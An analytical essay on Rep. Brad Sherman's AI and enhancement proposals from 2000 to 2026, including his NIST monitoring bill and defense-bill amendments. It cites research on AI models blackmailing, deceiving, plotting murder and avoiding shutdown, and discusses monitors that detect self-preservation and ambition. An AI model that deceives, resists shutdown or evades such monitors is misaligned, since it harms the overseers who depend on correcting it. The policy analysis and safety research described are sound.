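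### Would enhanced people still be us?

At the 2003 hearing, the political scientist Langdon Winner objected to spending public money on "an eventual race of post-humans". The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that our species would be enhanced, not succeeded by another. He said that people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, and he defined humans as the species that seeks to extend its horizons. The chemist Vicki Colvin sided with him.

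Kurzweil's examples are good, since nobody thinks a brain implant makes a patient less human. But his definition is too generous, because an enhanced population that despised everyone else would still be extending its horizons and would therefore count as human. Ordinary people would take little comfort from sharing a species with it. Hayes testified about proposals for post-humans who could not have children with unmodified people, which would be a firmer dividing line. Without that barrier, "successor species" is probably the wrong name for what Sherman fears, which could be closer to a hereditary ruling class.

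The disagreement matters for AI policy because some of the people most worried about AI want to make humans smarter. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book Sherman cites as a warning. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* recommends investing heavily in several strategies once the world has shut down advanced AI development, and says raising human intelligence currently seems the most promising. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, suggests that smarter people could work out how to give a superhuman AI safe goals, a problem that looks too hard for today's researchers. It calls humans "pre-aligned" because they share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning.

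*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives a short argument for the same policy. Making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so raising it would probably help. However, smarter people could also build dangerous AI sooner, so the argument is stronger for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want AI development stopped first.

Sherman's rule would make it illegal to engineer the people Yudkowsky and Soares hope will solve the problem. In 2008 he drew an "absolute red line" at raising any animal's intelligence or enhancing a human being above the average. He would let doctors repair an embryo's heart that would otherwise fail at 40, but he thought a country that set out to breed "super Einsteins" would threaten other countries. He repeated the limit on intelligence in 2023, while accepting genetic engineering to prevent intellectual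 disability. It is less clear whether the rule covers choosing an embryo, since Sherman noted in 2008 that selection adds no new gene to humanity.

Whether Sherman's limit is wise depends a good deal on how much smarter the rescuers would have to be. Yudkowsky and Soares's reassurance covers "modestly smarter humans", who would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* discusses people so enhanced that they are in effect a successor species, and concludes that aligning them seems harder than aligning AI. If modest gains are enough, Sherman's limit gives up a useful defence against AI to prevent a fairly small danger. But the claim that the rescuers are safe because they are like us becomes much weaker if they would need enormous gains.

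A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a 2026 proposal to fund such work, objected that if human-level AI arrives within 15 years, the smarter humans will come too late. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this problem by stopping AI first, which would give the children as long as they need. But Sherman told the graduates that even a pause was unlikely.

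## What changed in the forecasts and proposals from 2000 to 2026

Sherman first raised engineered intelligence in the House on the evening of May 17, 2000. He asked for a commission, but didn't ask anyone to stop building anything. He had used most of his time on other subjects, including trade with China, before turning to a topic that he admitted had him stumped. His staff had warned that he would be the only person talking about it and would "look weird".

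According to the Congressional Record (2000), Sherman told the House that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever addressed the topic of engineered intelligence. But the April issue of Wired had carried an article by Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, arguing that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Three years later, the House Science Committee cited Joy's article in a briefing paper and noted that many experts thought it belonged in science fiction.

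### Slaves, masters and a commission

In 2000 Sherman worried at least as much about what people would do to engineered beings as about what those beings would do to people. He imagined an "almost self-aware" thinking machine that some people would feel free to use and others would embrace as a constitutional equal. On June 6 he asked how many decades it would be before a computer screen displayed the question "am I alive?" According to the Congressional Record, he said genetic engineers might create "our slaves or our masters", and he discussed the possibility of slaves at greater length.

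Sherman did not use the word "ambition" or raise the idea in his May speech or in his June remarks on genetic engineering and computers. He did mention self-awareness, but as a reason a being might deserve rights. He did not treat it as a reason to fear such a being until later.

He also credited a friend with the line that humanity's last decision is whether its successors will be carbon-based or silicon-based. He used the line in 2023 and 2026 without mentioning the friend.

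Sherman's forecasts were loose. In May he thought biological engineers might produce an intelligence well above the average person's within "20 years or 30 years or 50 years", and he gave no date for computers. In June he said it might not happen in the lifetime of those who, like him, had lost their hair, but would happen in the lifetime of some younger people in the room. Both times he proposed a national commission, which he hoped would advise later lawmakers. He joked that Washington creates a commission when it doesn't know what to do, which fairly described his own position, since he had several good questions but no policy.

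### The nanotechnology law

Sherman first had a chance to write any of these ideas into law in 2003, through a bill to fund nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. He defined the field very broadly, counting genetic engineering as "wet" nanotechnology and computer engineering as "dry" nanotechnology, which let him include both of his groups of engineers in one bill.

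Sherman took his 25-year forecast from an April 2003 hearing that was part of the committee's work on this bill. The witnesses were Kurzweil, Colvin, Winner and Christine Peterson, whose Foresight Institute worked to explain nanotechnology to the public. Sherman later said that all four agreed on 25 years, but even if they did, that would be weak evidence, because only Kurzweil was an AI specialist and the committee's written questions to the witnesses hadn't asked for a date. Kurzweil had already predicted human-level machines by 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, whose title Sherman had quoted to the House in June 2000 while admitting that he hadn't read the book. The 25-year figure probably came more from Kurzweil than from any consensus.

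When the committee met to amend the bill on May 1, Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, proposed reserving 5% of the research money for studying the social and ethical implications. The Hill's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reported that the Human Genome Project had set aside the same share. The bill authorised $2.36 billion over three years, so 5% would have been about $118 million. The committee rejected the proposal after members argued about whether to fix an amount at all, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). It accepted Sherman's amendment clarifying that the ethical research should cover the possible development of "nonhuman intelligence", a change SpaceNews also listed.

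By 2003 Sherman had added ambition to his argument. He told The Hill that nobody knew whether computer engineers could solve the problem of "creating a computer that's self-aware and ambitious", whereas genetic engineers were starting with material that already had both qualities. He was treating ambition as something computers lacked and might need in order to replace us. He kept the contrast in his 2007 address, but used it to urge DARPA to leave ambition out of its machines. He also stopped claiming that DNA is inherently self-aware, which was sensible because most organisms that have DNA, such as plants, are not self-aware.

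On May 7, 2003, Sherman spoke in the House partly to fill time until other speakers arrived, according to the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003). He said a new intelligence might protect us, compete with us or regard us "as pets". He didn't expect these issues to arise within the decade, but thought people would need more than a decade to decide how to handle them. The House then passed the bill by 405 votes to 19.

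After two months of negotiation with the Senate, the bill no longer contained the phrase "nonhuman intelligence". Section 2(b)(10) of the final version, printed in the Congressional Record's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), required the national nanotechnology programme to consider ethical and other concerns. These included the use of nanotechnology in enhancing human intelligence and "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Another section required a one-time study that would also cover both uses.

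The idea behind that clause is almost certainly Sherman's, because it pairs enhanced people with superhuman machines, as he does, and he had put the subject into the House bill. The exact wording is harder to attribute. In the final debate, Ralph Hall, the committee's senior Democrat, praised Sherman and Bell for championing the provisions on societal concerns but did not say who had drafted the language on AI. The new wording left out clever animals, which "nonhuman intelligence" would have covered.

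Congress did not set aside the 5% for ethical work that Sherman and Bell wanted, but it required the programme to report each year how much it spent on that work. The law's weakness was that it covered AI only through nanotechnology. The systems that worry Sherman now came mostly from better software, more data and far more computing power, so a nanotechnology programme was unlikely to control them.

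### The receding date

Sherman's later forecasts moved further away as AI improved:

| Occasion | Forecast | Roughly when | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 speeches | Engineered biology well above the average person in 20, 30 or 50 years | 2020–2050 | A national commission |
| 2003 hearing and bill | A machine above human intelligence in about 25 years, as Sherman later told it | 2028 | 5% of nanotechnology research money for societal questions |
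| 2005 UCLA address; 2007 address | A self-aware computer far above human intelligence in about three decades (2005) | 2035 | Avoiding self-awareness, "or at least ambition" (2007) |
| 2023 floor speech | A self-aware, ambitious AI, perhaps, in the second half of the century | After 2050 | 10% of AI research money for monitoring and prevention |
| 2026 bill | AI above human intelligence "within a few years", citing Sam Altman and others | About 2030 | A research programme costing "a few million" dollars |

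Sherman submitted a statement to the House Science Committee in 2019, nineteen years to the day after his first speech. The table omits it because it nearly repeats his 2007 address.

The 2003 estimate now looks very good. In the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They were forecasting ability, while Sherman's predictions of 2005 and 2023 also required self-awareness, so the comparison isn't exact. But in 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Sherman also said AI would probably not be intelligent, in his sense of the word, "for decades".

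The most likely explanation is that he was listening to different experts. Two days before the 2023 speech, two MIT professors had briefed House members on AI and compared it to a parrot, which can give the right response without understanding the words. Sherman repeated the comparison. In 2003 he had heard from Kurzweil, and in 2026 his office quoted Altman, who runs OpenAI. A legislator has to rely on other people's forecasts, but when Sherman presented each one, he gave little indication that the experts disagreed or that his own date had changed.

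The 2023 error also undermined his purpose, which was to get people to think about the danger early. He opened that speech by telling colleagues that the issue "will not affect us until the second half of this century", and they could reasonably have concluded that it could wait.

His proposal that day was much bolder than his forecast. He wanted 10% of all the money "we" spend on AI research to go towards monitoring for and preventing self-awareness, volition and ambition. He did not say whether "we" meant the government or everybody. If it meant everybody, he would have needed a way to make private companies contribute, because he had just explained that they wouldn't spend much on this voluntarily.

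### The small box on top of the big box

On June 14, 2026, 21 years after his first UCLA commencement address, Sherman told graduates that he had recently introduced "the most important legislation that I'll ever introduce". It was meant to fund research on what he called a small box on top of a big box. The big box is the AI, and the small box would monitor it for self-awareness, ambition, survival instinct and self-direction, and prevent them.

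The small box might not have to be as clever as the big box beneath it, just as a smoke alarm doesn't have to understand fire. But engineers know what smoke is, and nobody yet knows which signals inside an AI would reliably show that it had acquired aims of its own. Prevention is harder still, because an AI agent that works on someone's computer needs to know which program it is and what it is allowed to change, or it may overwrite its own work. If the small box suppressed all such knowledge, few people would want the big box. Sherman's 2007 fallback, a machine that is self-aware but not ambitious, would be easier to sell.

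*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a summary by the Office of Rep. Brad Sherman, explains that the bill of that name would authorise federal research grants and set up a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for American industry. The researchers would develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation, self-replication and goals of their own, and ways to prevent them. The bill does not try to stop anyone from building AI. His office describes the cost only as "a few million" dollars. It also says society is spending "trillions" on AI, so the bill's funding is a tiny fraction of the 10% he wanted in 2023, even if the large share spent on chips and buildings is excluded.

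Sherman's office says it developed the bill in consultation with Nate Soares, although the bill falls far short of the shutdown Soares wants. He may regard it as a useful start, but his help doesn't show that he thinks it would be enough.

Sherman's office names no cosponsors in the summary. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and Sherman would have to reintroduce it in the next one, where his party will control the House.

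### Two amendments to the defense bill

On June 18, four days after the speech, Sherman also tried to add two amendments reflecting his concerns to H.R. 8800, the annual defense policy bill. House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) gives 5 p.m. that day as the deadline for amendments, and his drafts are marked 3:37 and 4:20.

The earlier draft, Sherman's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. It would have said that the government should work with leading AI companies on research to control the ability of AI systems to develop self-awareness, ambition or their own goals. Meanwhile, his office argued that the companies had no interest in paying for this work. The two positions are consistent if the government pays and the companies provide access to their models.

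The second amendment is more interesting, because it required somebody to say what self-awareness and ambition would look like. Under the same title, Sherman proposed widening a definition in the bill to include any AI process that "may possess" at least one of several features:

- the capability to threaten the continuity of government or to cause a widespread loss of human control over essential systems;
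- signs of self-awareness, such as keeping and using "an internal model of itself over time", or "self referencing consciousness";
- signs of ambition, including misalignment, recursive self-improvement, hacking, or deception in pursuit of "uncontrollable goals";
- signs of "self-preservation as an instrumental strategy" or of avoiding shutdown.

The test for self-awareness finally makes clear that a machine does not have to be conscious, because an internal self-model is enough. But the test is too broad. A warehouse robot that tracks its own position and battery would pass, because it has an internal model of itself over time, even though it has no harmful plans.

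The signs of ambition oddly include hacking, which a person can order a machine to do, so an obedient tool for testing a company's security might qualify as ambitious. But the list no longer requires a survival instinct, which was central to Sherman's earlier definition. Survival appears separately, as a strategy. This is the idea of instrumental convergence, and it fills the largest gap in his earlier argument. Soares's book also makes that case, though his known contribution was to the bill, not the amendment.

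Filing an amendment only asks the Rules Committee to allow a debate. The committee proposed debating 312 amendments, but the House rejected its plan by 198 votes to 224 on June 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House later passed the defense bill. One amendment it adopted by voice vote ordered a strategy for adopting AI across the Department of Defense, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's list, *H.R. 8800*, which suggests what most members wanted from the technology. Sherman's sense of Congress would not be binding even if it were included in the final law. His definition could matter more because it would change which systems other parts of the bill applied to. Either would have to survive a compromise with the Senate. In *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, ASA did not expect that compromise before the midterm elections.

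Sherman joined 36 other members of both parties in another amendment to the same bill, to require licences for exporting certain computer chips. He had just urged the graduates to ask how to work with all nations rather than how to beat China. Chip controls can serve either purpose, because they slow a rival and may also give countries more time to cooperate, but China is unlikely to see them as an invitation to do so.

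### Does almost nobody study the worst risks?

Sherman argues for public money on the grounds that too little is being done about AI's most serious risks. He told the graduates that we devote "basically nothing" to making AI controllable. His office says that "virtually nothing" is being done about truly catastrophic risks, and that the little research companies do concerns smaller harms such as threats to privacy.

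Taken literally, this is wrong. Anthropic's blackmail experiments and Google DeepMind's work on shutdown both concern the behaviour Sherman wants people to study, and neither is about privacy. Sherman's own office cites research published in Nature that found AI models capable of deception and of plotting murder to achieve a goal. NIST could also build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which it already houses. MeriTalk reports that a newer bill would expand the information that federal evaluators can request from participating developers.

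His office also says the companies are spending heavily to convince the public that AI is benign. That may be true, but Anthropic published the blackmail results for its own model, which works against that aim.

Sherman would do better with a weaker claim. Spending on this research is very small compared with spending on making AI more capable, and much of the research happens inside companies that profit from the systems they test. Those are good reasons to fund independent research, even if the companies doubled their efforts.

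### How consistent Sherman has been

Sherman told the graduates that the threat remains unaddressed "despite my consistent efforts". Since the first speech, he has consistently linked genetic engineering with computing, compared both to nuclear weapons, and argued that the ethics will take longer than the science. This was an unusual position for a politician in 2000, and it still looks sound.

Sherman's fears have changed more than his repeated jokes and examples suggest. In 2000 he did not know whether people should want a superior species, and he gave much of his attention to the rights of engineered beings. By 2026 he was asking graduates to make sure that intelligence "remains a human monopoly". He had earlier described a machine that wondered whether it was alive, and he now wanted a small box to stop machines from wondering. If such a machine could have experiences, the moral question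 he raised in 2000 would still need an answer, and neither his bill nor his amendments contain one.

Sherman's remedies have become more technical, though not steadily larger. A commission would have produced advice, while the NIST programme would produce tools that engineers could try out. His staff once worried that he would look weird for raising the subject at all, but his bill is now among the milder ones. In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a fellow Los Angeles Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). In August George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan proposed that NIST track AI's ability to develop better AI. Whitesides's office presented this as a response to a statement by more than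 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, who wanted the government to help make it possible to slow automated AI development deliberately. In September Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

Sherman still describes genetic engineering as a threat to the human species and still wants limits on it, but his 2026 bill and his two amendments on self-awareness and ambition deal only with AI.
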